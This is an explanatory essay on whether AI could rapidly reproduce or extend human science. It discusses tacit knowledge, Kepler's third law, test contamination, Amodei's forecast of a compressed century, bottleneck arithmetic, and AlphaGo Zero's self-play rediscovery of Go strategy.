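# Could AI quickly reproduce human scientific knowledge? Forecasts, experiments, and the limits set by common sense and embodied knowledge

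## What it would mean to reproduce human science, and the kinds of knowledge involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read scientific papers, write programs, prove theorems and propose experiments, and some forecasters expect them to redo or add centuries of scientific progress within a few years. Whether that could happen depends partly on computers and partly on what scientists know, where they keep that knowledge, and how much of it a machine can learn by reading. Much of it is in writing, and the rest is in skills, instruments and working habits.

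Much of the dispute is about knowledge outside the published literature. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicists Georgescu and Narayanamurti compare science to an iceberg. Journals, books and preprints form the tip; one database, Dimensions, indexes some 170 million publications. Laboratory notebooks, manuals and technical reports, which are hard to find, lie just under the waterline. Knowledge that survives only in people's memories lies deeper, and a laboratory loses some of it whenever a technician retires. If they are right, a machine that has read all the published literature still lacks much of the knowledge that makes experiments work. Someone who expects fast progress can reply that a machine may not need this unpublished knowledge, or may get it another way.

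The two sides can also talk past each other, because "reproducing science" covers four quite different feats: reciting, deriving, rediscovering and extending.

### Four meanings of "reproduce"

Kepler's third law of planetary motion illustrates the differences well because it is short and Johannes Kepler left an account of how he found it. The Bavarian Academy of Sciences gives the modern wording in *The Planetary Laws*: the squares of the planets' orbital periods are proportional to the cubes of their mean distances from the Sun. With periods in years and distances in units of the Earth's distance, this becomes P² = a³. Kepler's own example, in *The Harmony of the World* (1619), was Saturn, which takes about thirty years to orbit the Sun. The cube root of 30 is a little over 3, and the square of that is a little over 9, which matches Saturn's distance from the Sun of a little more than nine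 times the Earth's.

A system *recites* the law when it has seen that sentence before and repeats it. It may also repeat the Saturn example, the date of the discovery, and the answers to standard homework problems. A good reference book does the same, and reciting the law isn't evidence of whether the system could have found it.

*Deriving* means reasoning from earlier knowledge to a later result. A planet on a circular orbit of radius a and period P accelerates towards the centre at a rate of 4π²a/P². If Kepler's law holds, so that P² = ka³ for some constant k, the acceleration is 4π²/(ka²). These two lines of algebra show that the pull weakens with the square of the distance, which is the core of Isaac Newton's law of gravity. The same algebra in reverse derives Kepler's law from Newton's. In both cases, somebody has already picked the right premises out of everything people believed at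 the time, and only the reasoning remains.

*Rediscovering* a result means arriving at it without having been given it, and the hardest version starts from raw observation. Kepler worked from the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared against the stars. These gave only angles, measured from an Earth that was itself moving, an idea that many scholars still found absurd. To get distances, Kepler had to triangulate. Mars returns to the same point of its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is somewhere else, so two sightings that far apart give two lines that cross at Mars. According to *Johannes Kepler* (2008), in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, he made at least seventy trials of one circular orbit for Mars, and gave up on circles after a later version missed Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent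 width.

He had also been wrong about the law itself. His first book, in 1596, gave a rule relating planets' periods to their distances, which put Jupiter at 0.574 of Saturn's distance. Copernicus's figures gave 0.572. The true law gives about 0.545, so on the distances then available, the wrong rule fit that pair of planets better than the right one. Its fit was visibly worse for the Earth and Mars, at 0.694 against 0.658. Kepler thought of the right rule 22 years later, on 8 March 1618. He made a mistake in the calculation, rejected the idea as false, and came back to it on 15 May, crediting seventeen years of work on Brahe's observations. A program that looks for a formula in a table of periods and distances skips nearly all of this, because a person has already turned the angles into distances and decided to look for a relation between these two columns.

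*Extending* means adding something that nobody had. Kepler's formula covered bodies orbiting the Sun. Newton found that the masses matter and that a more general law holds for any two bodies orbiting each other. An Austin Community College course page writes it as M₁ + M₂ = A³/P², with masses measured in Suns. Astronomers now use it to calculate the masses of distant stars. NASA/JPL's classroom sheet *Exploring Exoplanets with Kepler* lists the planet Kepler-452b as orbiting its star every 384.84 days at 1.046 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. From those numbers, the formula gives the star a mass of about 1.03 Suns, close to the 1.04 listed on the sheet.

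It is not always clear what counts as an extension. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, point out that a tiny modification can have large consequences, and that some discoveries look obvious in hindsight although everyone had overlooked them. They also imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction, and say that scientists would still want to know how it did so. Kepler complicates this, because he published his third law almost without comment, and his explanation, in a later book, relied on a magnetic push from the Sun and on planetary densities chosen to give the right answer. A machine that produced P² = a³ from Brahe's records would have matched Kepler but would still lack Newton's explanation of the law.

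Forecasts of rapid progress are mostly about extending scientific knowledge. Many tests are about the other three, because people can mark a test when they already know the answer. Rediscovery is the most interesting of these because it comes closest to new discovery.

### Common sense, tacit knowledge and embodied knowledge

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that people rarely write down because everyone has it. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for the American defence research agency DARPA, Gunning (2018) divides it into intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the facts an average adult knows, and notes that we are usually not conscious of using it. Davis and Marcus (2015) give the example of knowing whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and argue that scientific reasoning depends on knowledge of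 the same sort.

A year earlier, the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given a laboratory example in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014). To follow a chemical experiment with test tubes and beakers, one has to know that liquid can go from the tube into the beaker, and that it will spill if somebody holds the tube upside down over the table. Chemistry textbooks don't say this, and examiners don't test it because every student would get the question right. Davis could therefore imagine a program that handles the equations of general relativity but has no idea how things work in an ordinary room. His point concerns textbooks and exams, so it leaves open how much of this knowledge a machine might gather from other writing, such as novels and repair manuals.

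Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot, or does not, fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose starting point in *The Tacit Dimension* was that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they keep their balance, and some explain it wrongly. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives an example from science, the classification of insects. About 800,000 species were known at the time. Books list their features, but a person learns to identify new specimens only after many years of practice, much of it under a teacher.

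Polanyi also proposed a reason why skilled people find it so hard to tell others what they know. When we do something skilful, we attend to the whole and rely on the parts without focusing on them. A batsman watches the ball, and if he looks at his bat he misses. Each part works as a clue only while our attention is elsewhere, so inspecting it changes it. Polanyi accepted that people teach skills and that researchers can film a movement and break it into steps. But he argued that instructions always leave a gap which the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, and that whoever closes it has discovered something the teacher was unable to say.

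That reply works for some cases but is too strong for others. Scientists could put into words some of what they leave unsaid. Georgescu and Narayanamurti mention the reasons behind a design choice, the assumptions made when cleaning up raw data, and above all failed attempts, which published articles almost never record. Laboratories could write these down. Better records could therefore give machines this knowledge, but not the knowledge that nobody can put into words.

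Embodied knowledge is knowledge gained and used through a body that perceives and acts, such as how to handle a pipette. Some philosophers also include social skills and ways of reasoning. Polanyi gives the medical example of percussion, in which a doctor taps a patient's chest and judges what lies beneath from both the sound and the feel.

The three kinds of knowledge overlap. Percussion is both embodied and tacit, since the doctor could not describe the difference between a healthy thud and a worrying one well enough for a beginner to use the description. Choosing a promising question is tacit but hardly bodily. Polanyi (1966) held in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start from. Knowing that a test tube can spill is common sense with an embodied origin, since most of us learned about spilling with our hands as small children,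 but it is not tacit in Polanyi's strict sense because anyone can state it when asked. Polanyi went further and concluded that all knowledge is ultimately tacit, because even a written sentence does nothing until somebody understands it. He may be right, but a term that covers all knowledge cannot help sort easy cases from hard ones, so the narrower sense is the relevant one for machines.

### How a language model gets its knowledge

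A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of writing, split it into words or parts of words, and have a program predict each piece from the ones before it. The program is a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the pieces that actually came next more probable. Early in training, a model might continue "the squares of the periods are proportional to the cubes of the" with almost anything. Later it continues with "distances", and by then the numbers also encode a great deal about planets, proportions and Kepler. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, often by rewarding answers that a person or another program has marked as good.

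A language model's knowledge is spread across its parameters, with no entry for Kepler's law that somebody could look up or delete. That knowledge comes from whatever writing the developers could get. Georgescu and Narayanamurti estimate that only about 35 percent of the publications in the Dimensions database are free to read, and that a little under half are either free or from publishers that have public agreements with AI companies, not counting copies elsewhere on the internet.

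An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a programming environment or a laboratory robot. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Tools give the model information beyond what it learned in training and what its user types in. An agent can run a calculation, see that it failed, and try something else, which at least resembles what Kepler did in the spring of 1618.

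A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest material its training data is supposed to contain. Newer material can still get in through web pages with wrong dates or through later training. An agent with a search engine can also find material from after the cutoff, unless somebody restricts the search.

### Why contamination spoils the test

Suppose someone gives a model Brahe's observations and it produces P² = a³. It may have worked the law out, or it may have recognised the planets, recalled the law and written plausible steps towards it. The output could be identical. Contamination, the presence of a test's answer or strong hints of it in the training data, is close to certain for any famous result. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) face this problem with the classic algorithms of computer science in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. The training data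 of existing models includes all of these algorithms, and training a new model without them would cost too much.

Some researchers propose using unlearning, which is further training that pushes a model to stop disclosing a chosen piece of knowledge, and then setting the model a problem that the missing procedure would solve. It is hard to know what to remove. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, argues that a fair test must take out the result, its paraphrases, the intermediate steps that lead to it, and any indirect chain of facts from which a model could piece it together. For Kepler's law, that includes Newton's general version, every worked example about Jupiter's moons, the classroom sheet on Kepler-452b, and arguably the law of gravity, from which Kepler's law follows in two lines. Yet Yang also wants the model to keep some axioms to reason from, and any axioms sufficient for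 a derivation already imply the answer. The test's designer therefore has to decide which premises count as fair starting knowledge, and that choice largely determines whether the model is deriving the result or rediscovering it.

Unlearning may also hide knowledge without removing it. Zhao and colleagues say their method does not guarantee full removal, and Yang cites work in which a little extra training or a suitable prompt recovered supposedly unlearned material. A cleaner but more expensive method is to build a vintage language model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date.

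One can instead test an ordinary model on results published after its cutoff. *IdeaScientist* (2026) uses a version of this test for a system of agents that propose research ideas. The agents may search only papers from before 1 January 2026, and the target papers all came later. The researchers also asked each of five models about ten of the later papers, and none of the models recognised any. This check could reveal that a model had been exposed to a paper's title, but not that it had picked up the method from an earlier talk or a paraphrase. The researchers therefore describe their test as one with controlled search and do not claim that the models had no prior exposure to the ideas.

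## The forecast of a century of progress in a decade

The best-known forecast of very fast scientific progress is about biology. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, predicted that AI would advance biology and medicine as much in 5 to 10 years as human biologists otherwise would in 50 to 100. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience and now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He gains if people believe the forecast, though he warns that any part of it could be wrong. He gives reasons for the estimate and lists what would keep the speedup from being larger.

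### What Amodei assumes

The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei uses this term for a system, probably similar to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and giving people instructions, and it can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can run robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and the copies can work separately or together.

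In this definition, Amodei assumes much of what people dispute about tacit knowledge, because a system that directs experiments better than the best human scientists must have all the knowledge that the work requires, including what is unwritten. He does not explain how the system would learn the unwritten part. He sets aside whether and when such a system will arrive, and asks what would follow if it did. Someone who thinks that no machine can get this knowledge from text can therefore reject his premise and still accept every later step of his argument.

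In 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. These laws describe how models have improved steadily as developers used more computing power. On that schedule, powerful AI would arrive in 2027 or 2028, and biology would complete the predicted 50 to 100 years of progress some time between 2032 and 2038.

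### Why tenfold and not a thousandfold

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. Many are tools, such as gene editing, genome sequencing, better microscopes, and ways of making neurons fire with light. He expects that if AI made such discoveries ten times as often, most other progress in biology and medicine would follow.

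He thinks more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries, for several reasons. A very small number of researchers make them, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Many began as cheap side projects, so a lack of money did not hold them back. And most do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

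Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The same names might recur because early success brings a scientist money, good students and the best equipment. It is also easy to say in hindsight that a discovery was overdue. Amodei's main example needs a correction. He writes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, and took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. But in 1987 a Japanese team reported only a set of odd repeated DNA sequences. In 2005 several groups compared the sequences between the repeats with viral DNA and guessed that the repeats were involved in immunity. Experiments with bacteria and viruses confirmed the guess in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. AI might well have made the 2005 comparison sooner, since the work needed only a computer and enough viral sequences. But a genius who had read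 everything in print in 1990 would have had little reason to think of gene editing, and somebody would still have had to do the laboratory work.

Amodei also explains why he doesn't expect biology to make 100 years of progress in one year. A great many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the building of new instruments. Experiments take time and often depend on the results of earlier ones, so he expects a delay that no amount of intelligence can remove. Yet he is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would also be at least a hundredfold speed-up. Ten years, unlike one, leaves time for a long series of slow experiments, with an enormous number of other series running in parallel.

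He grants five limits altogether:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age no faster because a clever system is watching them.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some things are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, such as the motion of three bodies that attract one another.
- Laws, habits and ethics slow things down, as in clinical trials.
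- Physical laws set limits of their own, for example on how fast a signal can travel.

He expects AI to find ways around most of these in time, but not the last. It might, for instance, learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because by then something other than intelligence will be limiting progress.

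### Counting research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar number by estimating research effort. They measure AI's research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute the same amount. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate the growth of AI's effort by multiplying two trends. The computing hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let the same hardware run about ten times as many copies of an equally able model each year. Together these give 25-fold growth a year.

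Suppose that at some point AI systems contribute exactly as much research effort as humans do, one unit each. If the trends hold, a year later human effort has grown to 1.04 units and AI effort to 25, so the total has risen from 2 to about 26. After another year, AI effort alone is 625 units. Over a century, human effort growing at 4 percent a year adds up to about 1,240 times what humans do in the first year. AI effort, growing 25-fold a year from the same starting point, would pass that total in its fourth year.

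MacAskill and Moorhouse are themselves more cautious, expecting a century of technological progress in under a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers. In the post announcing the paper, they add that this holds even if computing power stops growing soon and AI does not speed up its own development. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the years 1925 to 2025 passing ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later, and astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Their main worry is that people would still make decisions at the old speed, as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

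MacAskill and Moorhouse measure growth in thinking, but twenty-five times as much thinking would produce twenty-five times as much progress only where science is limited by a lack of thinking. They partly accept this, and expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The speedup for science as a whole therefore depends on how much of it is limited by thinking rather than by experiments.

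In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme case, a "speed superintelligence" that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours multiplied by a million is 913 years). But Bostrom pointed out that the material world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, so it would prefer to work with digital objects. Growing a bacterial culture overnight would seem to take more than a thousand years.

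### The bottleneck formula

A short formula shows how much of this speed would reach the finished result. Let p be the share of a project's time that AI accelerates, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. So:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The law also applies to a biology project. Suppose a project takes 300 days, with 270 spent on reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 30 on growing cells. An AI that does the desk work a hundred times as fast finishes it in 2.7 days. Growing the cells still takes 30, so the project takes 32.7 days, about a ninth of the original time.

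| Share of time accelerated (p) | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI accelerates half of the work, the overall speed-up never exceeds 2, however fast the AI is. When it accelerates nine tenths, Bostrom's mind that is a million times as fast as ours gives a speed-up of almost exactly 10, about 9 percent more than the 9.2 from a mind only a hundred times as fast as ours. This is one way to explain why Amodei's number can stay near ten even though his machines are so powerful. But the formula gives a tenfold speed-up only if AI accelerates work that takes up at least 90 percent of the time in biology, and it is doubtful that desk work takes up that much.

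*How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Anthropic's economists, combines 207,000 research sessions with a survey and an economic model to estimate how much AI could raise scientific output. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news account of the work, the model predicts that if AI did all the non-physical work, output for the same research budget would rise 15- to 16-fold in some fields, such as computing and statistics. It would rise three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. With current AI, and assuming that everyone adopts it, the model predicts about a twofold rise in computing and statistics and a 1.4-fold rise in chemistry. Nobody has yet observed such gains.

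If 40 percent of the time is unaffected, the simple formula gives a speedup of at most 2.5, so three to four looks too high. Perhaps some of those fields spend less than 40 percent of their time at the bench. More likely, the economic model assumes that laboratories can move money from desk work to bench work, or that more analysis can replace some experiments, and the simple formula includes neither. The three- to fourfold estimate, which comes from Amodei's own company, is well below his tenfold. It does not refute him, because he assumes a system that also invents new methods and changes how biologists do the physical work.

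### How the slow part could shrink

The formula represents a project as a fixed list of steps and calculates how long one project takes. Someone who expects a larger gain can dispute both choices.

Running projects in parallel can speed up science without speeding up any single experiment, so long as the projects do not need each other's results. A hundred cultures in a hundred incubators take as long as one culture in one incubator, but they give a hundred results. Amodei relies on this when he accepts 1,000 years of progress in ten years but rejects 100 years in one. However, a hundred incubators need space, supplies and people to look after them, and copying a language model provides none of these. AI might design robots to do the work, but somebody would have to build them first.

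AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, the formula caps the overall speed-up at a factor of 2. But suppose most of those experiments are dead ends, and AI chooses well enough that the team needs only a fifth as many. If the slow part shrinks by a factor of r, the formula becomes 1/((1 − p)/r + p/s). With p = 0.5, r = 5 and s = 100, the speed-up is about 9.5, close to Amodei's number.

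So a great deal depends on r, and nobody has a good general estimate of it. Its value depends on how many of today's experiments a better-informed scientist would have skipped. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out that the record of failed attempts is missing. A system that has read only the successes will repeat some of the failures, which lowers r. In fields where laboratories keep good records and share them, r could be much larger.

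People can also change the procedure itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use drug testing as their example. Some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the discussion should move on to whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They put Amodei's forecast of a compressed century among views that often ignore such obstacles, which is a little unfair, since he lists the obstacles at length and expects AI to help remove them. They differ from him in thinking that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace.

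Scientists are already changing how they work, though not always in a way that speeds up the project they would have done anyway. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped pushing Anthropic's model Claude towards his own problems and looked for ones that suited it. The result was a toolkit for exact calculations that turn up in many sciences. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the connections were often correct but of little scientific interest, and specialists had to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. In the terms of the formula, Schwartz picked projects with a high p. If many scientists do the same, the measured speed-up will be large, and part of it will come from a change in which questions they study.

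New steps can also reduce the gain. If checking the AI's output adds a tenth of the original project time, then with p = 0.5 and s = 100 the speed-up falls from 2.0 to about 1.7. Checking does take time in practice. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

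### Output that rises without progress

In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dispute the assumption made so far, that finishing projects faster means making progress faster. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet several measures of progress stayed flat or fell. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the production-progress paradox. If far more papers have not brought far more progress, something else is holding science back, and AI that helps people write still more papers may not help. They compare using AI this way to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

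Some researchers measure progress by how often new papers displace the older work they cite, and others ask scientists to compare discoveries from different decades. Both measures are open to dispute. Neither captures everything people want from science, and old discoveries may look grander because they have had longer to prove useful. Later discoveries may also be harder to make, which would explain flat progress despite growing effort and make AI especially welcome. But the paradox still weakens the research-effort argument, because human research effort grew enormously in the twentieth century and few people think progress grew in proportion.

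Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that AI could keep a wrong theory in use by improving its predictions. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could always add another epicycle, a small circle riding on a larger one, to match the observations better. With modern prediction software, they might have matched them so well that nobody saw a need for Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun.

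According to Aiken et al. (2026), the scientific system rewards speed and volume, which makes AI attractive whatever its effect on rigour. They cite a 2025 survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37 percent a year earlier, while only 22 percent of American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, reports that individual scientists who use AI gain influence, while science as a whole concentrates on fewer subjects. Scientists may be choosing subjects with plenty of data because AI works well there, which would raise output in those subjects without advancing the neglected ones.

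### Answering questions and asking them

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, questions whether the models would be geniuses at all. In *The Einstein AI Model* (2025), he argues that developers were training models to be excellent students, and that excellent students often make ordinary researchers. Wolf says he got top marks as a student but found he was quite mediocre at research. A great scientist asks a question that nobody else has thought of, or doubts something that every textbook accepts. Models that give the expected answer would produce what Wolf calls "a country of yes-men on servers". He wants tests that reward a system for challenging what it learned in training, or for making a bold proposal from a small hint.

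Wolf also uses CRISPR as an example but draws the opposite lesson. Amodei thinks the long delay before it was used to edit genes shows that biology had too few clever people making connections. Wolf thinks that seeing a bacterial defence as a general gene-editing tool takes a rare kind of originality, which more knowledge does not supply. The history of CRISPR can't settle the dispute, because they agree on what happened and disagree about whether AI would have seen that use.

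Since Wolf wrote, AI has overturned something that experts believed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry, although the question came from Paul Erdős, who had posed it in 1946. Studies of how scientists use AI suggest a similar division of labour. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask ChatGPT what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but usually bring their own idea when developing a specific research question. In Anthropic's data, generating ideas and hypotheses made up only 4.2 percent of scientific sessions with Claude and 2.1 percent with its programming tool, although the scientists in its survey called this the most important activity for new discoveries. They may find the models poor at it, or they may enjoy doing it themselves.

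In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, in fields from chemistry and medicine to the social sciences, and asked them to assess hypotheses that language models had produced from puzzles in the scientists' own work. The result in the title fits Wolf's complaint about yes-men. But each model started from a puzzle that a human had already found, so the study tests how well models answer such puzzles, not whether they can find new ones.

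In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025), Karthik Duraisamy, an engineer at the University of Michigan, sorts the obstacles into three gaps. The abstraction gap concerns forming new concepts, the reasoning gap concerns telling causes from correlations, and the reality gap concerns contact with experiments. He thinks closing these gaps matters more than making models larger or running them for longer.

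The bottleneck formula describes only the reality gap well, because slow experiments take a known amount of time. It doesn't account for steps that never succeed. If a system cannot form the concept that a problem needs, it will still fail when it runs a hundred times as fast. Ernest Davis's worry about programs that master equations without everyday common sense concerns this kind of failure too. Amodei would reply that his definition of powerful AI excludes such failures, which is true, but it means that his forecast depends heavily on that definition.

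### What scientists report so far

Liao and colleagues report that 98 percent of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the survey asked 250 people to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI and say whether AI would bring it sooner. Even someone who expected to save a single month could say yes. Anthropic asked a harder question of 528 researchers, most of them in the life and health sciences and already familiar with AI. About 40 percent thought models would carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and about 64 percent by 2035, while 16 percent thought this would never happen.

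Evidence about the present is more useful. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of them used AI every day. On average, they said that it saved them almost seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, doing the same work in 38 hours is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The scientists estimated the savings themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. Google also sells the kind of tool being studied. Even at face value, the gain is far below tenfold, which is expected because current tools fall well short of the system Amodei describes.

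Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of the scientists in the same survey had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also described a shift towards safer questions and a lot of time spent checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. Hall reports the same contrast in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The bottleneck formula predicts this pattern when AI speeds up thinking but not testing.

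A backlog of ideas can help if somebody can tell which ones are best. A scientist with fifty ideas and time to test five can then pick the best five, and is better off than one with only five ideas. If AI ranks hypotheses well, a long list raises r in the extended formula because fewer experiments are wasted; otherwise, AI only makes the list longer. The survey does not show whether AI ranks them well. In an interview with Gamble, Codreanu said only that discovery still depends on kinds of tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

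## Go and mathematics, where answers can be checked without experiments

A computer can play a game of Go or check a proof without any laboratory work, so p in the bottleneck formula is close to 1. If AI can redo centuries of human learning quickly in any subject, it should be able to do so in these two, and in Go it did so in three days.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. People have played it for thousands of years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had started by learning from the games of human experts. In 2017 *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

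### Learning by self-play

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network, the same kind of adjustable formula as a language model. Its numbers start out random, so at first the program plays random moves. It then improves by repeating four steps:

1. The network takes the position on the board and proposes moves, giving each one a probability. It also estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 to 1.
2. A tree search improves on these proposals. It follows 1,600 imagined lines of play, uses the network to evaluate where each one leads, and returns most often to the moves that turn out well.
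3. The program plays one of the moves that the search tried most. It does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends and the rules give a winner.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network, so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.

The search has to divide its time between moves that already look good and moves it has hardly tried. At each point it picks the move with the highest value of

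Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1. The search has tried A ten times, with an average result of 0.1, and has never tried B. With c = 1, A scores about 0.27 and B about 0.32, so the search tries B next. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

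After 1,600 tries, the share of tries each move received is usually a much better guide than the network's first guess, and these shares become the target for training. If π stands for the shares, p for the network's probabilities, v for its predicted result and z for the actual result, training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights in the network. A better network improves the next search, which gives better targets. Every thousand training steps, the newest network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

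Search still improved AlphaGo Zero's play after training. The strongest version was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The same network was rated 3,055 when it played its first guess without any search.

### What AlphaGo Zero found, and in what order

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online.

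A person playing two-hour games day and night would need about 1,100 years to play 4.9 million of them. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing them one at a time would have taken it about twelve years, so it must have played more than 1,500 games at once. Much of the speed came from running many copies of the game in parallel, which requires only computing power.

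The program also rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over generations. Silver and colleagues name five common ones that turned up in self-play during the three days, among them the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer and "attach and draw back". A sequence can turn up once by luck in millions of games, so the sequences the program played most often are better evidence. At 10 hours, its most frequent corner sequence began with a weak move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play often, and later it was a variation that nobody had known.

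Its play over full games changed in a similar way. At 3 hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it could keep groups of stones alive and build territory, and at 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once.

But AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, which surprised its developers. In a ladder, one player chases a stone diagonally across the board, and the stone escapes only if a friendly stone lies on its path. Teachers explain ladders early because they are simple, with the same few moves repeating until the chase reaches another stone or the edge of the board. One plausible reason for the delay is that a person sees the pattern after two or three steps and skips to the end, while the program had to follow the chase move by move. If so, the order in which people learn things doesn't reliably predict what a machine will find hard.

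AlphaGo Zero is probably the cleanest case of rediscovery. It trained without human games, so it could not have memorized the joseki (standard corner sequences) it found. Its play also differed from that of human professionals. A network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted 54 percent of professionals' moves, against 49 percent for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training, yet AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within the first 24 hours. The approach also worked for other games. According to DeepMind (2018), its successor AlphaZero found familiar chess openings by itself, along with the importance of king safety and pawn structure.

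### What people supplied

DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", which is true only of knowledge about how to play well. The developers supplied the rules, the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original, and a network design from image recognition. Two changes to the design of earlier AlphaGo networks each added about 600 Elo points. The three days of training don't include the years of human research behind these choices.

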